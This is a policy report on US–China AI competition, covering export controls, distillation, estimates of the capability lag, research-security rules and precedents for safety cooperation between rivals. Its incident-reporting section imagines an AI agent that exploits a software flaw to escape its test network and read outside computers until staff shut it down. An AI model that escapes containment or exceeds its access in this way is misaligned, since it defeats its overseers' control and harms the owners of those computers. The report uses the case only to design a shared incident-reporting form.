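If scarcity leads to sudden advances, Chinese research should have shifted towards efficiency after the controls, and this should have improved China's position relative to the United States. There is some evidence of the shift itself. Jin and colleagues found that after October 2022 Chinese research put relatively more emphasis on subjects such as compressing models and running them on small devices.

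They also counted forks on the software site GitHub. A fork is a developer's own copy of someone else's project, usually made to change it. Around major American policy events, forks of language-model projects rose by 0.143 a week per project on the Chinese side and by 0.012 on the American side, a difference of about one fork per project every seven or eight weeks. The difference was largest around the chip controls.

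Jin and colleagues present these results as associations, and other causes could explain them. OpenAI released ChatGPT less than eight weeks after the first controls, which changed what AI researchers around the world worked on. Both governments had also been promoting open-source AI before October 2022. In addition, a fork shows that a developer wanted to use a project, not that they invented something new.

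Evidence from other industries suggests that decoupling hurts Chinese firms' performance. *Mapping U.S.–China Technology Decoupling* (Han, Jiang and Mei, 2024) uses patents from both countries to measure how far each field of technology had decoupled. More decoupling was associated with more Chinese patents, but also with lower productivity and market value among Chinese firms. Those firms may have been putting their effort into replacing things they could once have bought. The data come mostly from before the chip controls, and patent counts are a poor measure of progress in AI because much of the important work is never patented.

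The clearest effect of the chip shortage may be on how openly Chinese companies release their models. A company without enough chips to serve its users can publish the model and let others run it. Mint pointed out that Hugging Face, an American company that hosts models, can get Nvidia chips even if DeepSeek can't easily do so. Jin and colleagues found that American researchers, including those at companies, work with Chinese models about as readily as Chinese researchers do. The chip controls may therefore have made Chinese AI more visible to Americans, by giving Chinese companies another reason to release models that anyone can study.

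### What a sixteen-fold deficit should mean

A rough calculation shows how much efficiency, distillation and foreign computing have to explain. Effective computing power is the amount of hardware multiplied by how well the software uses it. Suppose that at the frontier it grows 15-fold a year, with a factor of 5 from more and better chips and a factor of 3 from better algorithms. With a sixteenth of America's computing power, the share that 80,000 Hours reports, and equally good algorithms, China is then behind by

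ln 16 / ln 15 = 1.02 years,

or about 12 months, close to the 13 months that researchers have estimated. But the observed lag is about half a year. In half a year effective computing power grows by √15, or 3.9. China is therefore performing as if its deficit were 3.9 instead of 16, which leaves a factor of about 4 to explain.

The Institute for Progress estimates that distillation closes about half the gap, which 80,000 Hours compares to giving Chinese companies four times as many chips. That would account for all of the remaining shortfall. The match is meaningful only if the institute measured the effect of distillation separately, because the two figures would agree by construction if it inferred that effect from the shortfall.

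All the inputs are uncertain, and the answer changes a good deal with them.

| Assumption | Effective deficit | Expected lag | Factor left to explain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic case | 16 | 12 months | 4.1 |
| Effective computing power grows 8-fold a year | 16 | 16 months | 5.7 |
| Effective computing power grows 30-fold a year | 16 | 10 months | 2.9 |
| The count missed China's rented and smuggled chips | 8.8 | 10 months | 2.3 |
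| Chinese algorithms are six months behind | 28 | 15 months | 7.2 |
| China puts four times the share of its total into its largest run | 4 | 6 months | 1.0 |

The fourth row uses the Institute for Progress's estimate that rented and smuggled chips make up about 45% of Chinese computing power. If the 16-fold figure already includes those chips, they can't also explain the remainder. The fifth row matters for decoupling because if American companies keep their methods secret for six months, China has more to make up, and its actual performance becomes harder to explain.

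The last row most weakens any conclusion drawn from the factor of 4. No country trains a model with all its chips. Most are used to answer users' questions or run experiments, or belong to companies other than the one training the model. Suppose, hypothetically, that the largest American training run uses 5% of the national total and the largest Chinese run uses 20%. On a scale where the United States has 1,600 units and China has 100, the runs use 80 and 20. The deficit is then 4 and the expected lag is six months, which leaves nothing to explain. Chinese companies do have fewer users to serve, and because they publish their models, others do some of the serving.

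For at least one Chinese company, however, the national ratio understates the handicap. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) finds that in 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing power as two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, put together, so at least one of them spent less than a twentieth of what Anthropic did. A proper calculation would need the computing power used for each model, including failed runs and experiments, but companies in both countries now disclose very little of this.

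### Delays at Z.ai and Moonshot

The first detailed reports that American measures were putting Chinese companies behind schedule came in late November 2026. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, a Reuters story based on unnamed people familiar with the companies, says Z.ai planned to release its next flagship model, GLM-5.5, that month but missed the date. One of the people blamed this partly on American safeguards against distillation. Z.ai still hoped to finish by the end of the year, but the new limits on rented computing power could push the release into 2027.

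The rule can't be the main reason Z.ai missed a November date, because it took effect only on the 19th and gave existing suppliers 90 days. If the report is right, losing access to American models' answers was enough to slow a leading Chinese developer. That is better evidence of dependence than the number of exchanges, but it comes from one anonymous source, who named only a partial cause.

Moonshot is more exposed to the rule because it rents its computing power and prefers foreign suppliers. It released Kimi K2 in July 2025, K2.5 in January 2026 and K3 in July 2026. According to the same report, Moonshot expects the interval between models to grow from six months to 12 or more if it loses all foreign computing, and Kimi K4 may not arrive until the middle of 2027. K3 was about five months behind the American frontier at release. Just before its successor arrived, Moonshot's best model would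 be about 11 months behind if new models came every six months, and about 17 months behind if they came every 12.

Both companies are already adapting. Moonshot has looked for computing power in Europe, plans to approach Chinese chipmakers, and has turned to distilling models from Google and Meta, one of the people said, though the company has denied that distillation explains K3. Z.ai released GLM-5.4, built on an existing model with 750 billion parameters, and claims that a new design lets it match models three to four times the size. If independent tests confirm this, it will be a good example of engineers under pressure finding a substitute, in this case for the larger model Z.ai had meant to release.

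Reuters' sources may have had reasons to exaggerate. A company that wants Washington to relent would like the rule to look damaging, and so would officials who want credit for it. The forecasts are still useful because they give dates. If K4 appears in January 2027 and is close to the American frontier, it will have beaten a forecast.

### Other Chinese routes to general AI

A country that can't match its rival's computing power might look for a kind of AI that needs less of it. Researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) have tracked this possibility in Chinese publications. *China's Advanced AI Research* (2022) identified 30 Chinese institutions working towards general AI, meaning systems that can cope with unfamiliar situations. Their work ranged from ordinary machine learning to AI modelled on the brain and direct connections between brains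 and computers. *Chinese Critiques of Large Language Models* (2025) argued that American and European companies have bet heavily on language models, while China funds both those and other approaches. The West could be badly placed if language models stop improving.

Much Chinese work also concerns embodied AI, which learns and acts through robots and other machines. Kulacki (2025), in *China and the United States Are Racing Towards Different Ends in AI*, relays a Chinese expert's view that the idea of general AI doesn't drive party policy or most companies' investment. Chan likewise thinks Beijing cares more about using AI in factories, hospitals and government. The Chinese company Unitree said it made over 5,000 humanoid robots in 2025. But American companies still lead in self-driving cars and in the models that control robots, according to Chan, so the United States hasn't neglected embodied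 AI.

None of these alternatives seems to have changed the two countries' relative position. R1 and K3, the Chinese models that alarmed Washington, are large language models of the same general kind as the American ones, and their efficiency techniques are changes within that design. The tests that rank models consist mostly of text questions and computer tasks, so an analyst who relied on them could miss a breakthrough in another area, such as robot learning, for some time.

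CSET's work shows how to reduce that risk, because most of it uses papers that Chinese institutions publish. For now, anyone who reads Chinese and looks for the alternative routes can find them. These routes existed before October 2022, so even if one succeeded, it would be hard to attribute the success to the controls.

### Slowed down, or pushed towards self-reliance?

Chan thinks the controls have slowed Chinese AI in the near term by making large amounts of computing power hard to get, but may speed up China's chip industry over a longer period. Nvidia had at least 90% of the Chinese market for AI chips before 2023, and Chinese chips had 41% of it in 2025. Huawei expected to make 750,000 of its newest chips in 2026, and Meituan trained LongCat 2.0 on Chinese chips alone.

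Market share exaggerates this progress. If Chinese companies sell 10 chips and Nvidia sells 90, and the United States then blocks 76 of Nvidia's, the Chinese share rises from 10% to 42% without any increase in Chinese output. Chinese output has grown, but from a low base. 80,000 Hours reports that the United States makes about 50 times as much AI computing power as China, and that only about 16% of Huawei's AI chips in 2026 contain Chinese-made memory. American chips will still supply about two-thirds of Chinese AI computing power at the end of 2027. So for the next few years, the slowing effect probably outweighs the boost to self-reliance, though over ten years the reverse could easily be true.

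China's drive for self-reliance in chips predates the controls. In 2014, Beijing set out to become a leader in every major part of the chip industry by 2030. Chan argues, plausibly, that American restrictions made the effort much more urgent, but their effect should be judged by comparing China's progress with what it would have achieved under its existing plan.

Nobody knows how fast Chinese AI would have progressed without American restrictions. Kulacki acknowledges this, then concludes in the same sentence that the restrictions have failed to slow China down. China's rapid progress doesn't prove that, because it might have been faster without them. Supporters make the opposite mistake when they credit the controls with the whole American lead. Chinese developers also have less money to spend. Alibaba planned to invest about $53 billion in AI over three years, while Microsoft spent about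 $80 billion in 2025 alone, so a gap would probably exist even if Nvidia could sell to anyone.

Comparing Chinese companies with one another would come closer to an answer, because they depend on foreign computing to different degrees. If Moonshot falls behind in 2027 while rivals with chips in China keep pace, the rule on rented computing is the likely reason. But if the companies publish their methods, those with chips would be helping those without, and the comparison would understate the effect on China as a whole. It would also miss the effect on American companies, which are short of chips too and buy most of those that don't go to China. The controls can therefore widen the gap by speeding up American AI as well as by slowing Chinese AI.

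## Expert assessment: what can be shared without giving away capability

A government can refuse to sell chips to a rival, but deciding which knowledge to withhold is harder. Some of what AI researchers know would help a rival build stronger systems, while some would mostly help it avoid accidents that could also harm other countries. The evidence for telling the two apart is mainly expert argument.

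### Bostrom's kinds of openness

Bostrom (2017), in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, treats openness as several separate choices. A developer can publish its source code, scientific ideas or data, and it can be open about its safety techniques, its goals and what its systems can do. Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, judges these choices by how they affect two problems, getting advanced AI to do what its designers intend and getting the people who control it to use it for the common good.

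Publishing code and science brings benefits in the short term because more people can use good methods. Bostrom worries about the final stage of a race to very advanced AI. If every developer has the same algorithms, only computing power and data still separate them, so more developers end up close to the front. Close races of this kind were dangerous in the formal models. A leader with a less careful rival two months behind can't take the six months it needs to build and test a safety mechanism, or accept a mechanism that makes its system much slower.

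Sharing algorithms also makes hardware matter more. If the United States has about 16 times China's computing power, sharing methods would remove only the part of the American lead that comes from better methods.

Bostrom writes that openness about safety techniques seems "unambiguously good", as long as it doesn't reveal too much else. Developers can overestimate a system's safety more easily than its ability, because a system that can't do a task visibly fails at it. Outsiders can correct these overestimates. Openness about capabilities helps governments prepare but may also intensify the race. Bostrom also welcomes openness about goals, because a developer that expects to benefit from a rival's success has less reason to cut corners. In the racing models, that expectation would count as lower enmity.

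Bostrom lists data but does not assess it separately. Krakovna (2016), in *Clopen AI*, considers papers and data safer to share than code, because other researchers struggle to rebuild a working system from a paper. That difficulty looks like weaker protection now that Chinese developers adopt each other's published methods within months, though they can often study the models as well.

Developers could also be open early and become secretive later, which would bring the early benefits of openness without its later danger. But Bostrom points out that openness is not a credible promise to share the gains if the developer can withdraw it. China's move towards closing its best models illustrates the problem.

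### Four risks in four areas

Bucknall and colleagues identify four risks of cooperation between rivals. Joint safety research could advance the world's most capable AI. It could help the rival more than it helps the leader. It could expose secrets about other strategic technology, such as weak points in a country's digital infrastructure. And it could give a partner a chance to do harm, for instance by hiding a flaw in a shared tool.

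The first two risks are easy to confuse. Suppose country A's best model scores 100 on some test and country B's scores 92. If a joint project produces a technique that adds two points to each, the scores become 102 and 94, which advances the frontier but leaves the gap at eight points. If A had already been using the technique in secret, A would stay at 100 and B would rise to 94, cutting A's lead to six points without advancing the frontier.

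The assessment covers four areas of work. The table keeps the original wording of the ratings, under shorter headings.

| Area | Moves the world frontier | Helps the rival more | Reveals other secrets | Gives an opening for harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal/moderate | Minimal/moderate |
| Protocols | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| Infrastructure | Minimal/moderate | Minimal/moderate | Moderate | Moderate |
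| Evaluations | Minimal/moderate | Minimal/moderate | Moderate | Minimal/moderate |

No rating is higher than "moderate" and none is quantified, so the table is more useful for ranking the areas than for deciding whether any is safe enough. It also leaves out benefits, which Bucknall and colleagues set aside for later work, and an area could be low-risk because nothing important happens in it.

One objection to sharing safety research is that it often improves capability. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare a model's answers, and developers train the model to give the kind people prefer. This reduces harmful answers, but it also makes the model better at following instructions and therefore more useful. This side effect is called a capability externality. Bucknall and colleagues accept the problem, and add that some projects might advance dangerous capabilities so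 much that a country shouldn't pursue them even alone. They largely avoid the problem by choosing areas in which researchers check or describe AI systems instead of improving them. As a result, the four areas include hardly any research on training models to behave safely, though that may be what both countries most need.

### Verification: developing the checks together

Working out what data a developer used to train a model is evaluation, while confirming that the developer used a particular dataset is verification. Neither side would learn how to train a better model from, for example, a method for confirming how much computing power went into a training run.

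Doing this research together could ease the rivals' distrust of each other's checking devices, and it makes the method more likely to run on both countries' equipment. The United States and the Soviet Union worked together in a similar way on measuring nuclear tests in the Joint Verification Experiment. Besides computing power, Bucknall and colleagues suggest work on audits whose results outsiders can confirm, on marking AI-generated images and text, and on mathematical proofs that a system meets its specification. They consider existing proof methods badly inadequate for language models.

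A partner could sabotage the work by hiding a flaw that later lets it fake compliance. The proposed remedy is to develop the tools in the open and pay outsiders who find flaws. This suits software better than chips, which outsiders can't simply download and examine. Bucknall and colleagues acknowledge that hiding a flaw would be much harder with some methods than with others.

Their low ratings apply mainly to developing a check. Inspectors who enter a data centre to use the check may see the centre's security systems, so the inspection trade-off that Coe and Vaynman describe applies again.

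### Protocols: writing down what both sides know

Protocols rank lowest for risk because they mostly record existing knowledge. A safety framework, for example, sets out which capabilities a developer would treat as dangerous and how it would respond. Several American developers have published frameworks, and leading Chinese developers have signed safety commitments drawn up by a think-tank under China's industry ministry. Officials could compare these documents without seeing any developer's model.

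Governments may still use standards for national advantage. To prevent favouritism, World Trade Organization rules require members to use international standards instead of domestic ones. Bucknall and colleagues write that Chinese actors have used this requirement to justify imposing telecommunications standards on foreign companies in China, after pushing those same standards through an international body. They argue that such misuse is the exception and that the most influential standards bodies still work well.

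That addresses how often it happens, but not how much it would matter in AI. A biased definition of a dangerous model could burden one country's whole industry. They suggest that protocols specify outcomes instead of actions, which would help because two developers could then meet the same requirement in different ways.

### Infrastructure: shared tools and shared computers

The risk of sharing infrastructure depends on what the partners share. In 2024, an international network of AI safety institutes ran a joint pilot test using two software packages for testing models, Britain's Inspect and Singapore's Project Moonshot (unrelated to the Chinese company Moonshot). Many similar tools already exist, so sharing another gives a rival little advantage.

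A shared computing cluster for safety research is a more serious proposal. A partner could tamper with it or use it to train a dangerous model. Bucknall and colleagues reply that misuse would be easier to detect on a shared machine than on a private one. But an American government that restricts the computing power Chinese companies can rent in Malaysia is unlikely to help pay for a cluster they can use.

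### Evaluations: tests that teach

Testers have to bring out a model's best performance to find out the most it can do. Researchers found that telling a language model to "think step by step" improved its results on many tasks. Testers adopted the technique, and developers built it into some of their products. Any rival that had learned it during a joint test could have built it into its own products too.

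Tests of whether a model could help someone build a biological, chemical or nuclear weapon require specialist knowledge to write and mark, and a good set of questions may show a partner which steps the experts consider hardest. A precise score also gives anyone who wants a dangerous model something to aim for.

Bucknall and colleagues recommend working on less sensitive subjects, such as whether a model produces false or biased content, or on the general reliability of tests. They also point to early trials of protected computer environments that keep the test questions private. Working on less sensitive subjects is sound but gives up much of the value, since governments most want to test for weapons and cyber attacks. When a model's weights are open, as with GLM-5.2, governments can fill some of the gap by testing it separately.

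### American rules: publication is no longer enough

The United States has had a rule for combining openness with security since 1985. Under President Reagan's National Security Decision Directive 189 (NSDD-189), the government controls federally funded basic and applied research by classifying it, and leaves unclassified research unrestricted unless a statute applies. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Fundamental Research, National Security, and the Quiet Shift Facing Universities* (March 2026) describes the directive as still current.

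Under export law, giving controlled technical knowledge to a foreign national can count as a "deemed export" even if nothing crosses a border, and may require a licence. But research is exempt if the scientists intend to publish it and have accepted no restrictions for commercial or security reasons. A Chinese doctoral student at an American university can therefore help develop a new training method that the group plans to publish. If a sponsor insists on secrecy, the university may need a licence, depending on the technology, the student's nationality and affiliation, and the intended use.

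The exemption depends on whether the work is intended for publication, not on how dangerous it is. It covers an efficient training method intended for a journal but may not cover a confidential warning about a safety flaw. This is almost the reverse of Bostrom's ranking.

Washington has also introduced rules on research funding and partners. A presidential memorandum of January 2021 aimed to protect federally funded research from misappropriation, and the Biden administration told agencies to collect more information from universities and require security programmes. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Research Security Policies* raises the question for Congress of whether, and in what ways, the risks of open research now outweigh its benefits.

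The Pentagon's Section 1286 list, which names foreign institutions it considers a risk to research, has become the main tool for restricting research collaboration. AAU, an association of leading American universities, notes that the 2025 defence act barred Pentagon funding for universities that do fundamental research with listed institutions, and that the 2026 act extended the restrictions. In January 2026 the Pentagon also barred research awards to companies on a separate list of Chinese military companies and ordered more spot checks, according to the Department of War's *The War Department Strengthens Measures to Protect DOW‑Funded Research*.

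The restrictions tightened further in July. Quaggin (2026), in *US National Science Foundation to ban projects with flagged Chinese institutions*, reports that the foundation replaced case-by-case approval with a full ban on work with restricted institutions and their employees. *Pentagon list threatens US science edge* (2026), from the state newspaper China Daily, reports that the Pentagon added some of China's most prominent universities to its list, and cites experts who expect substantial harm to American research.

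By October, audits of 30 American universities had led to more than 80 actions to end foreign relationships. Peck (2026) reports in *Academic institutions sever foreign research ties to comply with Pentagon order* that the universities had been at risk of losing federal funding. Some of the terminations described in the Pentagon statement, reprinted in The St. Kitts Nevis Observer as *Department of War Announces Research Security Mitigation Results From Academic Institutions*, were precautionary and involved institutions that weren't on the list, so the effect went beyond the named targets, as it did with the China Initiative.

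Some members of Congress have introduced a bill that would go further, according to Asianet Newsable's *US lawmakers introduce bill to block China from federal research*. It would bar federally funded institutions from joint projects, co-authorship, data sharing and staff exchanges with restricted entities. It would allow waivers, only with notice to Congress, for national security, scientific advancement or public health, which could in principle cover AI safety.

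NSDD-189 therefore still applies, but it protects less than it did. An American university can lose its funding over a joint paper even if the paper is exempt from export controls. The new rules also depend mostly on who the partner is. Bucknall and colleagues had identified this gap in the screening of research partners, which seldom considered the particular technology.

The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 placed export controls on the weights of closed models that took at least 10²⁶ operations to train. It exempted published weights, as well as closed models less powerful than the best published one, according to Mondaq's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls On AI*. The Commerce Department believed at the time that no existing model met the criteria. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 removed the control, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026).

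The government can still restrict a model without such a rule. It imposed the June 2026 licence requirement on Anthropic's newest models through an unpublished letter, according to National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models*. Foreign users regained access to Fable on 1 July, but Mythos remained limited to approved American institutions. Because a letter may suddenly end access, foreign safety researchers can't plan long projects that depend on it.

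### Chinese limits on people and technology

China restricts travel by people with this knowledge. University researchers, nuclear scientists and executives of state companies have for years needed permission to travel. In 2026 the government extended the requirement to founders, researchers and executives at private AI companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek, according to The Straits Times' *China expands travel curbs to top AI talent at private firms*. Previously, some engineers had to report their travel plans but didn't always need approval. Officials choose whom to restrict by their importance to the country, not just by rank or employer.

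By September, the spouses and children of some AI and chip executives also needed approval to travel, even for short trips, according to The Business Times' *China broadens travel curbs to encompass family of top AI talent* (2026). Both reports rely on unnamed sources, and nobody outside the government seems to know how many people the limits cover. Separate, public rules that took effect on 15 September allow exit bans on people whom officials consider a danger to industrial or technological security, according to The New Indian Express' *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026).

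Beijing also acts when a company tries to take technology abroad. It ordered Meta to unwind its $2 billion purchase of Manus, an AI company that had started in China and moved to Singapore. It then limited American investment in sensitive technology companies.

The same researcher can face restrictions from both countries. An American university may have to turn down a Chinese partner because of her employer, and Beijing may also refuse to let her travel because of what she knows. A travel ban stops researchers from sharing trade secrets at conferences abroad, but it also stops them from discussing safety there.

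### A joint form for reporting AI incidents

Existing public databases of AI incidents rely on news reports. Bucknall and colleagues suggest that countries agree on what counts as an incident, which incidents to report, and who should receive what information. American and Chinese researchers could, for example, design a common reporting form.

They try it on an invented case. An AI agent uses a flaw in common software to leave its test network, then reads files on outside computers for six hours before staff shut it down.

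| Item on the form | What a rival could learn | Possible treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Date, duration and harm done | That the company has an unreleased system able to do this | Share, with the harm in broad bands |
| How staff noticed and stopped the agent | Which monitoring works and where it has gaps | Share the general method, without site details |
| The software flaw | A way to break into other computers | Share after a repair is available |
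| The instructions and tools given to the agent | How to get more out of its own agents | Withhold |

The form itself does not advance the global frontier, because it only lists what to report. A completed report might advance it slightly, since knowing that an agent can do something may encourage others to try to achieve the same. Withholding the agent's instructions and tools limits this effect.

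The same item creates most of the second risk. If the American company had found a better way to organise its agents, a full description would help a Chinese developer more than it would help the company, which already had the method. The same would be true for an American developer if the incident had happened in China.

The report could also expose sensitive information about the owner of the outside computers, especially if the owner is a power company or an army. The form should therefore record the type of victim but not its name or network layout.

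A hostile partner could exploit a reported software flaw before others repaired it, or send false reports to waste the other side's time. It could also push for a definition of "incident" that favoured its own developers. If the form covered only models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, it would probably catch more American models than Chinese ones, because American developers have more computing power. Limiting it to models with open weights would mostly burden China. Defining an incident by what the system did would avoid both biases.

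Agreeing on a form for reporting incidents fits the "minimal" ratings for protocols, but completing it is closer to a joint evaluation. The more useful reports cover incidents that are not already public, and these reports also carry more risk.

The law also treats the two stages differently. American export controls would probably not prevent researchers from working on the blank form, because they could publish it. But an American professor couldn't use National Science Foundation money to write it with an employee of a restricted Chinese university, and a DeepSeek engineer under the travel limits would need Beijing's permission to attend a meeting abroad. Confidential reports fall outside the exemption for published research, so any that contained controlled technology could need a licence. The incident channel that the two governments are negotiating might be a better route for those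 reports.

### Measuring what experts have judged

All of this is structured judgement, mostly by people who favour cooperation. The 2025 assessment has 22 authors, who work at Western universities, think-tanks and research groups. None lists a Chinese institution, and they hope their work will support further cooperation. Bostrom is more wary of openness, but he too reasons from assumptions and calls his conclusions tentative. A fair first check would be to have security officials in both countries, including opponents of cooperation, rate the same 16 combinations separately. Wide disagreement would show that the ratings depend heavily on who makes them.

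Capability externalities are easier to measure. Researchers could train two copies of a model, one with a new safety technique and one without, and test both for safety and general ability. Suppose one technique halves the rate of harmful answers but adds 3 points on Epoch AI's index, while a monitoring tool prevents almost as many harmful answers and adds 0.2 points. The frontier rises by about 14 points a year, so the first gain equals about two and a half months of progress and the second about five days. Before approving a joint project, a government could set a limit on the capability gain, measured in days of progress.

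One way to measure leaks is to give one group of specialists everything a joint project would share and another group only public material. Both groups would try to work out what the project had withheld, such as the instructions in the incident report. The difference between their success rates would be an estimate of how much the exchange gave away.

Organisers could test the claim that open development protects joint tools by planting flaws and counting how many reviewers find. If they hid 20 flaws and reviewers found 15, a similar flaw would have a 25% chance of surviving review. But a saboteur needs only one flaw to survive. If a saboteur planted three, each with an independent 25% chance of escaping notice, there would be a 58% chance that at least one remained.

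## Case record: safety arrangements between rivals

Experts can rate the risks of cooperation in advance, but only experience shows whether rivals keep their agreements. Four questions help in judging an arrangement: whether anyone used it, whether any party could check that the others complied, whether it outlasted a crisis, and whether it changed what outsiders did.

### Precedents from the nuclear age

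In June 1962 President Kennedy ordered coded locks for American nuclear weapons kept in Europe, so that nobody could fire one without permission. That December John McNaughton, a Pentagon official, described the locks in a public speech, partly in the hope that Moscow would copy them. A Soviet missile fired without permission would have killed Americans, so the United States stood to gain from sharing the idea. Soviet engineers later installed their own locks, though it is unclear how much the speech influenced them. Neither country could inspect the other's locks, and other countries did not have to adopt them. Britain, an American ally, protected its air-dropped nuclear bombs with little more than a simple key until it retired them in 1998.

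The 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement has the best record of the Cold War arrangements. American and Soviet warships had been harassing each other for years, and in May 1967 an American destroyer collided with Soviet ships twice in two days. Under the agreement, captains had to keep clear of each other, use common signals and stop aiming guns or missiles at the other side's ships. Officers from the two navies met every year to review complaints. In October 1973, during the war between Israel and its Arab neighbours, about 150 American and Soviet ships were in the Mediterranean. Soviet crews practised attacks on American aircraft carriers, but nobody opened fire. The navies kept meeting after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan.

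Captains could check compliance themselves, because they could see whether a gun was pointing at them. Britain, France, Japan and several other countries later signed similar agreements with Moscow. Some harassment continued. In February 1988 Soviet ships deliberately bumped two American ones in the Black Sea, where the two governments disagreed about the right of passage.

In the Joint Verification Experiment, the United States and the Soviet Union measured each other's underground nuclear explosions. A 1974 treaty limited underground tests to 150 kilotons, but the United States had not ratified it because American officials doubted their measurements of Soviet tests. An explosion in Kazakhstan produces stronger distant tremors than an equal one in Nevada, so a Soviet test within the limit could appear to exceed it. In August 1988 Soviet scientists measured an American explosion in Nevada,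 and in September American scientists measured a Soviet one in Kazakhstan. The Americans buried a cable near the bomb and measured how fast the blast crushed it, which depends on the size of the explosion. The experiment helped the two governments agree on new measuring rules, and the treaty came into force in December 1990. The Soviet Union had held its last test that October, so American scientists never measured one under the treaty.

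The Open Skies Treaty, in force from 2002, let its members fly unarmed aircraft with agreed cameras over each other's territory and share the photographs, and they made more than 1,500 flights. The treaty stayed in force after Russia seized Crimea in 2014, but the United States complained that Russia was restricting flights over Kaliningrad and near Georgia's breakaway regions. The United States left in November 2020, and Russia left in December 2021, two months before it invaded the rest of Ukraine. Members could easily detect a breach, since they knew when Russia had refused a flight, but they had no good way to make Russia allow it.

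The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, which is still in force, shows that a treaty can survive without stopping its members from doing what it bans. It prohibits the development and stockpiling of biological weapons but doesn't provide for inspections. The Soviet Union helped to negotiate it and then expanded its own weapons programme, which employed tens of thousands of people, many of them at supposedly civilian institutes. In April 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. The United States suspected a violation but couldn't prove it, and the programme's true scale became known only after Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran one of the institutes, defected to Britain in 1989. Boris Yeltsin admitted to the programme in 1992. Governments then spent years negotiating an inspection system, which the United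 States rejected in 2001.

The United States and China have had their own naval agreement, the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, since 1998, but it has not kept them talking in crises. After a Chinese fighter collided with an American surveillance plane in 2001, Chinese officials left the American ambassador's calls unanswered for hours. In August 2022 Beijing cancelled meetings under the agreement because Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House, had visited Taiwan. In February 2023 China's defence minister refused to take a call from his American counterpart after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon. The naval meetings resumed in 2024. In all three cases contact broke down when tension was highest and recovered later, which is worrying for anyone planning an emergency line.

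### From Bletchley to Lima

On 1 November 2023, at a British summit on AI safety, 28 countries and the European Union signed the Bletchley Declaration. The signatories, who included the United States and China, agreed that the most advanced AI models could cause catastrophic harm and that countries should study the risks together. They accepted no specific duties against which compliance could be checked. The practical work began the next day, when a smaller group of governments and companies, which did not include China, agreed that governments should help test models before release.

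China did not sign the ministers' statement at the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, and the United States refused to sign the main statement at the following one, in Paris in February 2025. Both countries signed in New Delhi in February 2026, again without accepting any binding obligations.

Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in late 2023 that their governments should talk about AI. Officials met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. The Americans raised Chinese misuse of AI, and the Chinese objected to American restrictions. The two sides published no agreement, and no second round followed while Biden was president.

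Biden and Xi met in Lima on 16 November 2024 and agreed that humans, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Four months earlier, China had suspended talks on nuclear arms control because of American weapons sales to Taiwan. The two governments could therefore agree on something narrow while a wider negotiation was frozen.

The promise by the United States and China to keep humans in control of nuclear launches required little change from either country. The United States, Britain and France had already made the same promise in 2022, and there was no sign that China wanted to automate a launch. Neither China nor the United States could check the other's compliance without seeing its nuclear command system, which is among its most closely guarded secrets.

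The Lima statement also leaves out the systems that inform the decision. In September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported incoming American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, correctly judged it a false alarm. If an AI system produced a more convincing false alarm, a president could order a launch because of it and still comply with the statement, since a human would have made the decision.

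### Company promises, institutes and a shared report

The Frontier AI Safety Commitments, announced at the Seoul summit in May 2024, were the first safety promises that Chinese and American developers made together. Sixteen companies signed them, and four more joined later. Each promised to publish a safety framework before the Paris summit in February 2025, to define the level of risk it would consider intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if it couldn't keep the risk below that level.

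Zhipu AI, now called Z.ai, was the only original signatory from mainland China. MiniMax and 01.AI signed later. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot, which make several of the models that have worried US officials most, did not sign. About a dozen signatories, none of them Chinese, had published a framework by around the deadline.

The Seoul commitments may still have influenced organisations that had not signed them. In December 2024 DeepSeek and Alibaba signed separate Chinese commitments drawn up by a think-tank under the industry ministry. In July 2025 the Shanghai AI Laboratory published a detailed framework of the kind that the Seoul companies had promised. It is hard to know whether the Seoul commitments caused either step, because Chinese regulators had their own reasons to want safety rules.

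Governments have split along political lines in their technical work on AI safety. In November 2024 nine countries and the European Union formed a network of national AI safety institutes, which has since run joint tests of models and changed its name to emphasise measurement. The members include the United States, Britain, Japan, Singapore and Kenya, but not China. In February 2025 China presented its own counterpart, the China AI Safety and Development Association. The network is probably the most heavily used arrangement of this period, but it is weak evidence about cooperation between rivals because most of its members are American allies or partners.

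The International AI Safety Report has involved both sides of that divide. Its advisory panel of national nominees has included China, and American researchers have contributed to it. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, leads the experts who write it. The first full edition came out in January 2025, before the Paris summit, and the second in February 2026. The report summarises evidence and deliberately makes no policy recommendations, so governments have nothing to comply with. It can help American and Chinese officials start from the same description of a risk. However, the United States declined to back the second edition, even though American researchers worked on it.

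### The dialogue of 2026

Donald Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May 2026, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen in November. The AI talks have run alongside their trade negotiations. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) reported on 21 September that officials had discussed AI during trade consultations just before Xi's state visit to Washington. He Lifeng, a Chinese vice-premier, and Scott Bessent, the American treasury secretary, led that round, according to *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a report by the Taiwanese news group UDN.

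During the September visit, Trump and Xi approved a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next round due in November, and a communication channel for AI-related incidents (Xinhua, *Urgent*, 2026). The White House described much the same result but called the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, and said the two leaders had agreed to use that name (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026). The Chinese foreign ministry continued to call it AI.

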